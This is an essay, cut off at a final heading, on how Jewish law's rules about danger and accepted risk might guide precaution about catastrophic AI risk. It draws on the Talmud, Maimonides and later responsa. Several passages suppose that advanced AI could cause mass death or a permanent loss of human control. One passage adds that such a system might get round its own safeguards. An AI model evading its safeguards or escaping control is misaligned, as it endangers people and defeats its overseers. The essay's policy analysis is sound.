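# Danger and accepted risk in Jewish law as models for precaution about advanced AI

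## How Jewish law regulates danger, and the question AI raises

Halakha, or Jewish law, is the body of rules that rabbis have developed over some two thousand years from the Bible, the Talmud, the medieval codes and later rulings. Besides prayer, food and the Sabbath, it covers safety, including what a householder must do about an open well, whether a person may drink from a river in the dark, and how much risk a labourer may take for his wages. Two of its doctrines on danger are in tension. The stringency rule, *chamira sakanta me'issura* (Talmud, Chullin 10a), holds that danger calls for stricter treatment than ritual prohibition, above all in cases of doubt. The accepted-risk principle, named after the phrase *shomer peta'im Hashem*, "God guards the simple", in Psalm 116:6, permits certain risks that the public commonly takes.

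Advanced AI brings the two doctrines into conflict. Its developers expect great benefits from it, and some of the same people warn that it could cause a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. The stringency rule would seem to make doubt about such a danger reason enough to hold back, while the accepted-risk principle would seem to permit carrying on, because hundreds of millions of people use AI without alarm. No rabbi appears to have published a ruling that applies both doctrines to an AI catastrophe, so an answer has to come from older sources, which were written about dangers such as roofs, snakes and leeches.

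### From the Talmud to a ruling

A rabbi who faces a new question starts from the commandments of the Torah (the first five books of the Bible) and from the Talmud, the record of legal debate that rabbis in Babylonia completed around the sixth century. The Talmud often leaves disputes open, so medieval and early modern scholars wrote codes that state the law as they understood it. The two most important codes on danger are the *Mishneh Torah* of Maimonides (1138–1204) and the *Shulchan Arukh*, which Joseph Karo published in the sixteenth century. When the codes do not settle a case, a rabbi writes a responsum, an answer to a particular questioner that later rabbis can treat as precedent. No supreme court chooses between responsa, so two respected authorities can give opposite answers and both keep their followers.

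Smoking is a good example. David Fried recounts in *U-shemor Nafshekha* that the American authority Moshe Feinstein advised strongly against smoking in 1981 but declined to treat it as a violation of the biblical duty to guard one's life. He compared cigarettes to fatty or spicy food, which harms some people but not most. Shmuel Wosner, an authority in Israel, answered that hundreds of thousands of people die early from smoking and that nobody may take it up. Both men worked from the same chapter of Maimonides. Fried thinks they probably differed over how dangerous cigarettes are. If he is right, they disagreed about medicine at least as much as about law.

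### The duty to avoid danger

The verses that rabbis quote most often for this duty are not, on their face, about physical danger. In Deuteronomy 4:9 Moses tells the Israelites to guard their *nefesh* (soul, or life) so that they do not forget what they saw at Mount Sinai, and in 4:15 he repeats the warning so that they will not make images of God. The safety reading appears in a Talmudic story (Berakhot 32b) about a pious man who is praying by the roadside and does not return an officer's greeting. The officer waits for him to finish, then tells him that his own Torah commands him to guard himself and that he could have had his head cut off. The man replies that he was standing before a greater king than any the officer serves, and the officer lets him go.

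So the safety reading comes from the officer, and no rabbi in the story endorses it. Din Online's *The Mitzva to Avoid Danger* (2020) reports that two later commentaries, the Maharsha and the *Minchat Chinukh*, objected that the verses in context concern the soul. Defenders of the reading answered that the body is the soul's instrument, so a command to guard the soul also covers the body.

The second source, Deuteronomy 22:8, is firmer. It requires anyone who builds a house to put a railing round the roof, so as not to bring bloodguilt on the house if someone falls. In the Talmud (Bava Kamma 15b), Rabbi Nathan derives from the same verse that nobody may keep a vicious dog or a rickety ladder at home. The ethicist Tsuriel Rashi (2020), in *Committing to endangerment*, concludes that the railing rule applies to safety hazards in general. The duty is mainly to other people who might fall.

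Maimonides joined the two sources in chapter 11 of his Laws of Murder and the Preservation of Life. In paragraph 4 he extends the requirement for a railing to every hazard that could kill. The owner of a well or a pit must cover it or wall it ten handbreadths high, and everyone has a positive duty to remove mortal dangers and to be very careful about them, for which he cites Deuteronomy 4:9. Paragraph 5 covers things that the sages banned because they threaten life. Anyone who ignores these bans and says "I will risk my life, what does this matter to others" (Sefaria translation) receives lashes for rebelliousness. In paragraph 6 he gives the examples. One may not drink with one's mouth to a pipe, or from a river at night, because one might swallow a leech. Water that has stood uncovered is also banned, because a snake may have drunk from it. Karo copied these rules almost word for word and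 added that the penalty applies to "things similar to them".

Fried argues that the duty in both codes covers only behaviour that could pose an imminent mortal danger, and that the popular idea of a commandment to eat well and exercise came much later, from a nineteenth-century handbook. "Imminent" may be misleading, because a roof can stand for years without a railing before anyone falls from it. In all of Maimonides' examples, a single accident can kill, however long it takes to happen.

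### Torah law or rabbinic law

Halakha distinguishes Torah laws, which have the authority of the Bible, from rabbinic laws, which the sages enacted and which are generally easier to set aside. Authorities disagree about whether the ban on endangering *oneself* is Torah law or rabbinic law, partly because Maimonides cites the Torah in one paragraph and the sages in the next.

Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Shomer Peta'im Hashem (1)*, a lesson from an Israeli rabbinical college, offers two ways to reconcile the paragraphs. Perhaps the Torah forbids endangering others, and the sages added the ban on endangering oneself. Or perhaps the Torah forbids both when the danger is serious, and the sages extended the ban to more remote dangers such as the leech. OU Kosher's *Ma'akeh*, a short guide from an American certifying body, adopts the second reading. Feinstein's responsum on smoking also supports it,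 because he took paragraph 4 to cover a hazard that threatens only its owner.

Later authorities disagreed over whether the prohibition on endangering oneself is Torah law or rabbinic law. Din Online places most of them on the Torah side, including Moses Sofer, the leading Hungarian rabbi of the early nineteenth century. It places Jacob Emden and the *Levush*, a code by Mordechai Yoffe, on the rabbinic side. But Yoffe was inconsistent. He wrote in one part of his code that the sages had relied on the verses in Deuteronomy despite their plain meaning, and in another that a person who endangers himself breaks a Torah prohibition. A later work, the *Shem Aryeh*, distinguishes cases by the degree of danger, treating a wall that threatens to fall or a shaky bridge as a matter of Torah law and a merely possible danger as a matter of rabbinic law.

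The dispute determines what exceptions the law can have. If the sages made the ban on self-endangerment, Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests, they could also lift it, so "God guards the simple" can permit a danger that everyone admits is real. If the ban comes from the Torah, the sages could not lift it, and the principle can only mean that the situation does not count as dangerous. Everyone now agrees that cigarettes are harmful, so the principle can permit smoking only if it applies to real dangers.

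The law is less tidy than this, because a Torah prohibition can have exceptions that also come from the Torah. In the eighteenth century Yechezkel Landa, the rabbi of Prague, forbade hunting for pleasure because the hunter needlessly exposes himself to wild animals, but he allowed a poor man to hunt for a living. He relied on Deuteronomy 24:15, the command to pay a labourer on time, which the Talmud reads as describing a man who climbs a ramp or hangs from a tree at the risk of his life to earn his wages. This permission to face real danger for a living is biblical, so even someone who holds that the Torah forbids self-endangerment can allow some of it, at least where there is a need.

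No authority seems to have applied this dispute to AI. If the accepted-risk principle permits real danger, the public's willingness to live with AI could be a reason to permit it even if those who fear a catastrophe are right. If the principle only classifies situations as safe, public willingness matters only as evidence of safety.

### Overriding a commandment and entering a danger

*Pikuach nefesh* is the duty to save life, which overrides almost every other commandment. The sages derived it from Leviticus 18:5, where God gives Israel laws to "live by", which they took to mean not to die by. *Organ Transplants from Living Donors* lists the three prohibitions that stand even at the cost of a life, which are idolatry, illicit sexual intercourse and bloodshed. Even a very small chance that a life is at stake is enough to override the other commandments. The Mishnah, the older layer of the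 Talmud, tells rescuers to dig through a collapsed building on the Sabbath even if they do not know whether anyone is under it or whether he is still alive (Yoma 83a). In most of halakha, a judge may go by what is true in the majority of cases. Sefaria's *Acceptable Risk* reproduces a passage in which the third-century teacher Samuel taught that the sages did not follow the majority where a life is at stake. In Exploring Judaism's *Halakha and the Assessment of Risk*, the Conservative rabbi Avram Reisner writes that parents may rush a child with croup to hospital on the Sabbath, although the attack will most likely pass.

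Whether a person may enter danger is a separate question from whether danger suspends the Sabbath. If the same threshold governed both, ordinary life would be impossible. People drive, fly and cross the street, accepting what Reisner calls "normal risk". The difference appears in Joseph Teomim's eighteenth-century *Peri Megadim*, which Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Shomer Peta'im Hashem (2)* examines. On the Sabbath, Teomim has rescuers dig however many doubts there are. Elsewhere he asks whether someone may enter a danger that is subject to a double doubt (*sfek sfeka*), two independent uncertainties that together usually permit what one alone would forbid. In Reisner's arithmetic for food, two even doubts leave a one-in-four chance that a dish is not kosher, and a person may rely on those odds. Teomim thinks the same reasoning might apply to danger but leaves the matter open. His hesitation suggests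 that he did not treat every danger that suspends the Sabbath as one that nobody may enter.

The lesson's explanation starts with the Tosafot, medieval commentators on the Talmud. They took "live by them" to mean that keeping a commandment must never lead to a death, so the commandments do not apply where there is any danger to life. This rule limits the commandments but does not establish how much danger makes an act reckless.

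Jewish law treats the small risk of death in childbirth as a reason to set the Sabbath aside, but not as a reason to forbid a healthy woman to become pregnant. On the Sabbath others may light a lamp for a woman in labour, even if she is blind. According to *The Laws Governing a Woman in Childbirth on Shabbos*, fear could endanger her, and she will be calmer if she knows that her friends can see what she needs. The same text adds that fewer than one woman in a thousand dies in childbirth. Community Magazine's *Medical Halacha* traces this figure to the *Maggid Mishneh*, a medieval commentary on Maimonides. It explains that because the risk is so low, helpers should do the work in an unusual manner where they can, a restriction that does not apply when they treat other patients whose lives are in danger.

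The permission in this example may rest on more than the size of the risk, because having children is itself a commandment, at least for men. Travel for pleasure fulfills no commandment, and the authorities disagree about whether it justifies a remote danger. Feinstein permitted a journey with a very remote danger even for enjoyment. Abraham Isaac Kook, the chief rabbi in Palestine under British rule, wrote to his son that an outing was not proper where there was even a remote concern about danger.

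Not everyone keeps the two thresholds so far apart. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a Jerusalem authority who died in 1995, admitted that he found the line hard to draw. Din Online quotes him as proposing that a thing counts as *pikuach nefesh* if most people flee from it as they would from danger, and that what most people do not fear is not a danger. Under that test, the same facts about human behaviour would do much to settle both questions.

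Applied to AI, the distinction implies that a government might be right to suspend ordinary protections, such as a company's trade secrets, to head off a small chance of catastrophe, even if the company did nothing wrong in taking that chance. This argument is a reconstruction from the sources, not a rabbi's ruling. Its obvious weakness is that the traveller and the hunter risk their own lives, while an AI developer would be risking everyone's.

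### Precaution, and what a model can be

In public policy, the precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before science has established a harm. Under its weak form, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, states should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage merely because full scientific certainty is lacking. Under its strong form, whoever wants to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe. *Pikuach nefesh* goes beyond the weak form, since it obliges people to act on a merely possible danger to life. Jewish law also permits normal everyday risks, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form, because nobody has to prove that a road is safe before crossing it.

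Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Mass death and extinction are plainly dangers to life, and they differ from Maimonides' well in their scale and lack of precedent. A permanent loss of control might kill nobody, so it is much less clear that a law about mortal danger covers it.

Whether the Jewish doctrines can serve as a model for handling such a risk depends on how the model will be used. An observant Jew who works at an AI company may want a binding rule, in which case the technical disputes, including the one over Torah and rabbinic law, matter a great deal, as does the judgment of the rabbi he asks. In a parliament the doctrines can only serve as an argument, and legislators who do not accept the Talmud's authority will want to know whether the reasons behind a rule hold for them too. The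 least demanding use is to borrow a pattern of reasoning, such as asking separately what emergency measures a danger justifies and who may choose to accept it. A secular regulator can adopt the rule requiring a roof railing as it stands. But "God guards the simple" attributes the safety of common risks to divine protection, which no regulator can rely on, so anyone who borrows it needs another reason to think that such risks are acceptable.

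## The case for precaution: danger is treated more strictly than prohibition

The phrase *chamira sakanta me'issura* occurs only once in the Talmud, near the end of a discussion in Chullin 9b–10a that is mostly about meat. The rabbis ask what people should assume when the evidence that would settle a question is gone. The steps of the discussion show how little evidence of danger the sages required before forbidding something.

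### The wolf, the fig and the flask

An animal with certain fatal defects, such as a hole in the intestine, is not kosher even if the butcher slaughters it correctly. Rav Huna, a third-century Babylonian teacher, held that correct slaughter gives the meat a presumption (*chazaka*) of being permitted, which lasts until someone learns of a defect. Rabbi Abba asks him about a wolf that runs off with a slaughtered animal's intestines and brings them back with holes in them (Hadran, *Chullin 9*, in Hebrew and English). The wolf may have bitten through a hole that was already there, which would mean the meat was never kosher, and nobody can now find out. Rav Huna replies that there is no need to worry about this, because the presumption still holds.

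Rabbi Abba objects, citing an older ruling that someone who sees a bird pecking at a fig, or a mouse gnawing a melon, may not eat the fruit, because a snake may have bitten it earlier in the same place and left venom. In both cases an animal makes a hole that could hide an older and more serious one. Rav Huna answers that Rabbi Abba is comparing a prohibition with a danger, and that danger is different.

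The later teacher Rava questions this rule, since doubt about a prohibition calls for strictness just as doubt about a danger does. A person may not eat meat that is as likely to be non-kosher as kosher, or drink water that is as likely to be poisonous as safe. The rule can therefore matter only where there is some reason to resolve doubt about a prohibition leniently.

Abaye, Rava's usual opponent in debate, offers a case where danger is treated more strictly than prohibition. If something may have become ritually impure in a public place, the law treats it as pure, yet nobody may drink water that stood uncovered where a snake could have reached it. Rava replies that the leniency about impurity is a special tradition, which the sages learned from the law of the *sota*, a wife who secludes herself with another man after her husband has warned her not to. Seclusion happens in private, so the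 law treats possible impurity as actual impurity only in private. Rav Shimi then raises the case of a weasel that walks over consecrated loaves with a dead creeping animal in its mouth. Nobody knows whether the carcass touched the bread, and the law treats the loaves as pure. This leniency also comes from the *sota*. Because a wife can be questioned about what happened, the stricter rule applies only when the doubt involves someone who can be questioned, which excludes the weasel.

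Rav Ashi settles the argument with a case about a flask of water for a purification ritual. If the owner left the flask open and finds it covered, the water is impure, because an impure person may have come in and covered it. If he left it covered and finds it open, the water may be unfit for the ritual, since a weasel could have drunk from it, but it is not impure. According to the summary in Dafyomi.co.il's *We Are More Stringent About Danger Than Isur*, Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi explained that rodents uncover things but do not cover them. For the ritual, the sages inferred what had happened from the usual habits of people and animals. They did not allow this kind of inference for drinking water. Even if the owner finds the water as he left it, and nothing suggests that a snake came near, he may not drink it.

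The eleventh-century commentator Rashi explained that people may rely on the majority in ritual matters, but if they find water uncovered, they must suspect that a snake drank from it, even though most of the creatures that could have uncovered it are harmless. Water, wine and milk become forbidden after standing open for only as long as a snake needs to come out from nearby and drink. Talmudology's *Chullin 10a ~ On the Safety of Drinking Snake Venom* quotes the definition of "nearby" as under the handle of the vessel itself.

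Yeshivat Har Etzion infers from Rava's challenge that the passage is about entering a danger, not about suspending the Sabbath. Everyone knew that a doubtful danger to life overrides the commandments and that a doubtful prohibition does not, so Rava would have had nothing to ask if the passage were about suspending the Sabbath.

The rule entered the codes through the fourteenth-century *Tur* and then through Moses Isserles of Kraków (the Rema), whose glosses adapted Karo's *Shulchan Arukh* for the Jews of central and eastern Europe. At Yoreh De'ah 116:5, Karo warns against putting coins in one's mouth, because a leper's saliva may have dried on them, and against leaving a knife stuck in a radish, because someone may fall on the blade. The Rema adds that one must beware of everything that leads to danger, such as walking under a leaning wall or going out alone at night, and must be more careful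 about a doubtful danger than about a doubtful prohibition. He also forbids relying on a miracle. The *Levush*, commenting on the same chapter, says that people should flee a city at the beginning of a plague and not wait until the end. By writing "everything," the Rema turned a conclusion about snakes and figs into a general rule, and any application to a new technology depends on that generality.

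### Why the usual rules do not settle a question of danger

Jewish law has several standard ways of resolving a doubt about food. If nine of a town's ten butchers sell kosher meat, a piece found in the street is permitted, because it probably came from one of the nine. The meat that the wolf damaged is permitted under Rav Huna's presumption. A dish can also be permitted if there is a double doubt about it.

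Avi Graff, in *Chamira Sakanta me'Issura*, a Hebrew article from Yeshivat Har Etzion, argues that these rules govern how a person should act but do not establish what happened. The piece of meat came from one particular butcher, and following the majority does not change which one. In a ritual matter this does no harm. Graff quotes Moses Sofer, the Chatam Sofer, who explained in his commentary on Avodah Zarah 30a that God is willing to forgo strictness about prohibitions. If a person relies on a double doubt and the food was forbidden, the Torah has still permitted it to him and he bears no responsibility. But nobody can bring back a life lost to a wrong guess about danger.

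This account also explains why the law is stricter about danger than about prohibition, even though a religious person ought to fear sin more than poison, since poison can kill him only once and sin may lose him the world to come. *Poison, Presumption, and the Limits of Legal Thinking and More Chulin 9-11*, a blog post on QOSHE, answers this problem with the Chatam Sofer's explanation. The Torah that makes food forbidden can also make it permitted, so food that passes the legal tests really is kosher, but snake venom stays poisonous whatever the law decides. The post adds that the Chatam Sofer elsewhere held that a rabbinic court's decision about the calendar could retroactively change physical facts, such as whether fruit had ripened. So he did not separate law from nature as cleanly as his explanation of the stringency rule suggests.

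The difference is easier to see with numbers. Avram Reisner, in his Exploring Judaism essay, works through a double doubt in which each uncertainty leans 80 to 20 towards a dish being kosher. The first gives an 80 per cent chance that it is. Of the remaining 20 per cent, the second clears four-fifths, or 16 per cent of the whole. That leaves

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

a 4 per cent chance that the dish is not kosher. Reisner says that such a double doubt might be used to permit the food.

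Reisner's figure of 4 per cent can also be applied to poison, which he does not discuss. Graff asks whether anyone who trusts the legal rules would drink from a cup that a snake has sipped from. If the chance of venom were 4 per cent, very few people with another cup in the house would drink from it. Someone who eats twenty-five dishes like Reisner's has about a 64 per cent chance of eating something forbidden at least once, which the law does not hold against him, but someone who set out to drink twenty-five such cups would have the same chance of being fatally poisoned.

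Authorities disagree about whether a double doubt can permit a doubtful danger. Joseph Teomim left the question open, but saw that the answer depends on how strong a double doubt is. A presumption does not permit a doubtful danger, so a double doubt cannot either if it is weaker than a presumption. If it is at least as strong as a majority, perhaps it can. Ovadia Yosef, later the Sephardi chief rabbi of Israel, collected the opinions in a responsum that Dafyomi.co.il summarises. Several authorities rank a double doubt above a majority, which would give a judge some basis for leniency. But Rashi would not let even a majority permit a doubtful danger, and David ibn Zimra, a sixteenth-century authority in Egypt, said outright that a double doubt does not help.

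The strict side has the stronger argument, at least on the Talmud's own example. As Graff points out, uncovered wine is already a case of double doubt, because perhaps no snake came, or one came but left no venom. The Mishnah (Terumot 8:4) still requires people to pour the wine away, even when it is *teruma*, the portion set aside for priests, which the Torah commands them to guard.

Graff notes an exception from the twentieth-century *Kovetz Shiurim*. People may rely on the testimony of two witnesses, and on general regularities about how the world works, even where there is danger, because these establish facts. This is in tension with Rashi's view of majorities, but the distinction is sensible. A witness who watched the jug all night can report that no snake came near it, whereas a count of the town's butchers does not show where one piece of meat came from.

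### Two ways to read the rule

Graff offers two readings of the comparison between danger and prohibition. In one, the sages saw endangering oneself as a prohibition like the others and ranked it above nearly all of them. Its high rank explains why people set aside the Sabbath or the Yom Kippur fast to save a life, and why the sages were stricter when a doubt concerned danger.

If this is right, the source of the prohibition affects which dangers it covers. Graff suggests several possible sources in the Torah. A person who must remove hazards from his house surely may not walk into them himself. Risking a life may also count as a fraction of murder, forbidden just as eating less than the punishable amount of a forbidden food is still forbidden. Or the ban may express God's general wish that people should live. Graff thinks the first argument, from the roof railing, might extend only to certain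 hazards, whereas the argument from murder would cover anything that could lead to a death. If the sages created the ban, it could also cover nonfatal injuries. A permanent loss of control over AI that killed nobody would be hard to fit under the argument from murder.

Graff prefers to read the comparison as applying only to doubt. The phrase appears only in Chullin 10a, where the whole discussion concerns uncertainty, and the sages were distinguishing two kinds of doubt that call for different thinking. Someone unsure about a prohibition can follow an almost mathematical legal procedure to reach an answer. That procedure is irrelevant if he is unsure whether a cup contains poison and has no way to find out, and he should act as if it does. Graff adds that nobody would think of drinking from the cup even if the sages had never forbidden it.

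On this reading, the long dispute over whether the ban on self-endangerment is Torah law or rabbinic law makes no difference. The reading also makes the rule much easier to use outside Judaism, because a secular regulator who has no reason to accept a ranking of the commandments can still see that a legal presumption does not neutralise venom.

Graff limits this strictness. Under the Torah, people are meant to live normal lives without treating every small worry as a real one, so for everyday foods he thinks perhaps only real dangers are forbidden. He would not extend this leniency to drinking from a lake at night or putting one's mouth to a gushing pipe, because permitting these things adds nothing to ordinary life. AI does not clearly fall on either side. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is now fairly ordinary, but only a few companies train systems more capable than any before them.

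### A life cannot be restored

The Chatam Sofer's explanation rests on the fact that death is final, and Maimonides had already applied this fact to circumcision. A Jewish boy should be circumcised on the eighth day after birth, and the Torah treats this commandment very seriously. But in his Laws of Circumcision (1:18), as Graff quotes him, Maimonides postpones the operation if there is even the slightest chance that it might endanger the child, because the boy can be circumcised later but a life can never be restored.

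Maimonides compares the mistake of delaying a healthy baby's circumcision with the mistake of circumcising a sick baby, who may die. Only the delay can be put right, so the argument holds even if the danger is unlikely, as long as the postponed act can still be done later. This is true of circumcision but less certain for a medicine that AI might help to discover, since some patients will die while they wait.

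The modern precautionary principle also covers irreversible harm. The Rio Declaration, as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Maimonides is stricter, because he requires the postponement without first weighing its disadvantages, while Rio calls only for cost-effective measures.

In one Talmudic case, someone did bring up the cost. A jug maker named Manyumin left a jug of honey uncovered and asked Rava whether he could still use it. In the exchange on Sefaria, Rava saw no problem, because honey is not one of the three liquids in the Mishnah and because the Torah is concerned for people's money. Rav Nachman bar Yitzchak objected that Rabbi Shimon forbade uncovered honey, and that Rava should not appeal to money when the sages disagreed about a mortal danger. Later practice seems to have leaned towards caution. Raskin's *Water Left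 in an Urn Overnight*, a modern rabbi's answer to a reader, lists honey among the drinks to which the concern applies.

### Applying the rule to advanced AI

Nobody seems to have argued in print from Chullin 10a to a catastrophe caused by AI. *Rabbinic Discourse on Artificial Intelligence is Upside-Down (Part 1)*, by rishonimpodcast, probably comes closest. It asks whether even a small chance that AI threatens humanity's existence should receive urgent attention, but it does not cite the stringency rule. A study sheet on Sefaria connects the duty to save life with the precautionary principle for industrial chemicals and asks people to consider long-term effects as well as immediate ones. The argument that follows extends the sources.

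Whether a new AI system could cause mass death is a question of fact, like whether there is venom in the cup. Much of the reassurance people offer about AI resembles the rules Graff calls procedures for acting, such as the assumption that a product is acceptable until somebody proves a defect. That assumption is a reasonable way to run a market, and it is close to Rav Huna's presumption about slaughtered meat. But the sages forbade the fig even though, as Ovadia Yosef observed, it too had a presumption in its favour. A company's legal right to release a system is therefore no evidence that the system is safe.

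The safety record of earlier models is better evidence, but a story in the Talmud shows how such a record can mislead. Brand, in *Pt3 Uncovered Liquids and Ritual Boundaries*, retells how nine people drank from an uncovered barrel unharmed, and the tenth drank and died. According to Talmudology's *Avodah Zarah 31b ~ Drinking Snake Venom*, the rabbis believed that a young snake's venom sinks, so the first drinkers could have taken clean wine from the top. Their biology was poor, but their reasoning was sound, because nine safe drinks are good evidence about the tenth only if all ten are alike. Each generation of AI is more capable than the last, so if the danger comes from capability, the harmlessness of weaker systems is little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

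Double doubt has a counterpart in AI. A developer might think it 80 per cent likely that a new system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, and 80 per cent likely that the safeguards would hold if it were capable. Multiplying the two remaining 20 per cent chances, as Reisner does, gives a 4 per cent risk. This method works only if the two doubts are unconnected, and here they probably are not. The abilities that would let a system cause a catastrophe may also help it get round its safeguards. If the safeguards would hold only half the time against such a system, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, but treating doubts connected in this way as unconnected makes the risk look smaller than it is. How likely harm must be to count as a danger in Jewish law is a separate question.

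The case for precaution is stronger when the harm can't be undone. Maimonides ruled that a sick baby's circumcision must be postponed because it can be done later, but a lost life can't be restored. Similarly, developers who delay an AI system for a few years can still build it when they understand it better, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Someone who accepts Maimonides' reasoning for one baby would need a good reason to reject it for advanced AI.

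The sages forbade people to drink water that had been left uncovered, but let them keep water in a covered jug. Dafyomi.co.il also cites Rabbi Yannai, who checked a ferry for leaks before he boarded it, since nobody should walk into danger expecting a miracle. Applied to AI, the rule would have developers build and test in conditions where a failure can be contained, and hold back any irreversible step until someone has found out whether it is safe. They would have to stop entirely only if no such conditions existed.

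### When the snakes are gone

One objection is that the sages believed the danger from snakes had occurred many times and that people had witnessed it. In a story at Sefaria's *Avodah Zarah.30a.5*, some men cover their leftover wine with a cloth, then see a snake pour water into the container until the wine rises above the cloth, and the snake drinks it. The Jerusalem Talmud, as summarized by Dafyomi.co.il, tells of a man who insisted on drinking uncovered wine on the eve of Yom Kippur. He reasoned that God had commanded people to eat and drink that day and would protect him, but he died before he had finished. The doubt about the fig was therefore only whether a familiar danger was present in one piece of fruit, whereas the doubt about AI is whether a danger of this kind exists at all.

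Several authorities also dropped the precaution where the hazard was absent. The Tosafot, most of whom worked in France and Germany, wrote (Beitzah 6a) that people there drank uncovered water without hesitation because such snakes did not live among them. Karo ruled the same way in the *Shulchan Arukh*. Graff takes this to mean that the ban had always been on endangering oneself, not on uncovered water as such, so it did not apply where there was no danger. Abraham, in *A Matter of Danger Is Treated More Stringently*, applies the same reasoning to the custom of not eating fish and meat together, which the sages forbade as unhealthy. He writes that if you are convinced there is no danger, there is no prohibition.

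Others kept the rule. Chaim Kanievsky, an Israeli authority who died in 2022, held that uncovered water remains forbidden even when one knows that no snake drank from it, because an enactment of the sages still binds after its reason is gone. The Vilna Gaon, the leading Lithuanian scholar of the eighteenth century, accepted the Tosafot's argument in his notes on the code, according to the Steinsaltz Center (2018), but Dafyomi.co.il records that he was very careful about uncovered drinks himself. The *Pri Chadash*, a seventeenth-century commentary, reports that a host in Egypt died from uncovered food and that everyone who ate it with him fell dangerously ill. It asks why anyone should risk his life when it is easy to be careful.

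The rulings about absent snakes support the objection less than they seem to. The Tosafot relaxed the rule because they knew there were no snakes in their area. Nobody has comparable knowledge about advanced AI, and the fact that no AI has yet killed everyone does not show that none could. The rulings do, however, allow a precaution to end when there is good evidence that the hazard is absent. Anyone who applies the rule to AI should accept that condition too, and say in advance what evidence would be enough.

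The objection about known hazards is harder to answer. As precedent, Chullin 10a covers a recognised danger that may be present in a particular case, and a rabbi could fairly decline to extend it to a danger that nobody has ever seen. But the reasons behind the rule apply more widely. An undiscovered venom is as deadly as a known one, and the Chatam Sofer's remark about lost lives makes no exception for new dangers. Scientists have acted on similar reasoning. Marcus, in *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls hearing about the 1975 Asilomar conference as a student at MIT's AI laboratory. The leaders in gene splicing had agreed to stop their research until they had techniques that would almost certainly keep any pathogen they made by accident from surviving in the wild, even though no such pathogen yet existed.

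The history of uncovered water is less comfortable for advocates of precaution. Snakes deliver venom by biting, and there is little reason to think they leave it in what they drink. Brand notes in *Pt1 Uncovered Liquids and Ritual Boundaries* that the Jews' non-Jewish neighbours did not share the fear, and that the rabbis explained the neighbours' good health by supposing that non-kosher food had made them immune to venom. An explanation like that can protect a mistaken belief from almost any evidence, and careful people kept pouring away good wine for centuries. The mistake did little harm, and the *Pri Chadash* defended the rule precisely because it was easy to keep. Slowing down AI would not be easy, and if the technology can save lives, a mistaken delay would lead to deaths it could have prevented.

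## The case for permission: God guards the simple

The story of the uncovered barrel, from which nine people drank safely before the tenth died, is on the same page of the Talmud as a leniency about snakes (Avodah Zarah 30b). Rabbi Eliezer ruled that a person may eat grapes and figs at night without worrying, though he can hardly see whether a snake has bitten them. He relied on Psalm 116:6, which Steinsaltz Center's *Avodah Zarah Daf 30b* translates as "The Lord preserves the simple." The simple, *peta'im*, are people who do not know enough to protect themselves.

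Jewish Vues' *Protecting the Foolish* counts five places where the Talmud uses this verse to permit something dangerous. It contrasts them with Shabbat 32a, where the rabbis forbid people to put themselves in danger and rely on a miracle. The verse cannot simply mean that God looks after careless people, because it would then excuse every danger the sages banned.

### The five cases

Samuel applied Rabbi Eliezer's leniency to the small hole that opens at the stem when someone picks a fig. This seems to conflict with the rule in Chullin against eating a fig that a bird has pecked, in case a snake bit it first. The Tosafot answered that the visible damage on a pecked fig is a reason for suspicion, and an ordinary fig has no such damage. Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Lammed, Part 4* points out that a snake may still have drunk from the stem hole. The leniency therefore depends on the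 absence of a warning sign, not on knowing that the fruit is safe.

In another case, the sages taught that a man who has intercourse with his wife on the ninetieth day of her pregnancy is like someone who sheds blood, because he endangers the fetus. In Hadran's *Niddah 31*, the rabbis ask how he could know which day it is, and Abaye concludes that the couple should carry on as usual and rely on the verse. Rabbis still give this answer. In *Should one avoid intimacy with his wife on the ninetieth night*, Cohen (2025) told a reader that nobody can know which night is the ninetieth, and quoted the same verse.

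In Ketubot 39a and Yevamot 12b, Rabbi Meir lists three women who may use an absorbent cloth as a contraceptive: a minor, whom pregnancy might kill; a pregnant woman, because a second conception might crush her fetus; and a nursing mother, who might have to wean her baby too soon. (Fathers could then arrange marriages for young daughters, a practice that Steinsaltz Center (2014) notes has ended.) The other sages replied that all three may continue marital relations in the usual way and that heaven will have mercy, again citing the verse. The Tosefta, an early collection parallel to the Mishnah, has "guarded from heaven" instead, according to Posen Library's *Contraception, Pregnancy, and Nursing*.

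The rabbis asked why the Israelites did not circumcise their sons during their forty years in the wilderness, and one answer was that the healthy north wind did not blow there. Rav Pappa inferred that nobody should circumcise a child or let blood on a cloudy day or when the south wind blows. But Sefaria's *Yevamot 72a* immediately adds that because the public now habitually disregards this danger (*dashu bei rabim*, "many have trodden on it"), God guards the simple.

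The same phrase settles a question about bloodletting in Shabbat 129b. Samuel recommended Sunday, Wednesday and Friday. He ruled out Tuesday because Mars, the planet of blood, was dominant then during an even-numbered hour, which people thought unlucky. The same was true of Friday, but the Talmud's answer is that many people already let blood that day, and God guards the simple. *Practical Focused Talmudic Astrology* (2013) suggests that they chose Friday because people ate fish or meat to recover from losing blood, and most Jews had these dishes only on Friday night. If so, the custom began out of convenience, without anyone setting out to test whether Mars was harmless.

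Translators differ over what the public had done. In Sefaria's translation, people have become accustomed to letting blood on Friday, while in Posen Library's *When to Let Blood*, most people have become "indifferent" to the danger. People who are accustomed to a practice have had a chance to see what happens, but indifference might mean only that they have stopped paying attention.

Only the passages on weather and bloodletting mention public habit. An essay in Yeshivat Har Etzion's lessons, which Jewish Vues attributes to Yehuda Amital, suggests that habit may lie behind the other cases too. That is hard to accept for the ninetieth day, because Abaye gave his permission to address a different problem, which is that nobody can identify the day.

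*Halachic Attitudes Regarding Danger*, an article from a Jerusalem centre for medicine and Jewish law, has a better explanation. It begins with the Tosafot Rid, a commentary by Isaiah of Trani in thirteenth-century Italy, which limits the principle to rare risks. Snakebitten figs, harm on the ninetieth day and the dangers to the three women were always rare, so the rabbis did not need to mention habit. Cloudy days and the influence of Mars had once been real dangers, but when many people ignored them and came to no harm, this showed that the risk had fallen to the same low level. On this account, a common habit of ignoring a danger is evidence that the risk is low only if the people who ignore it are not being harmed.

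### Is the danger gone, or only allowed?

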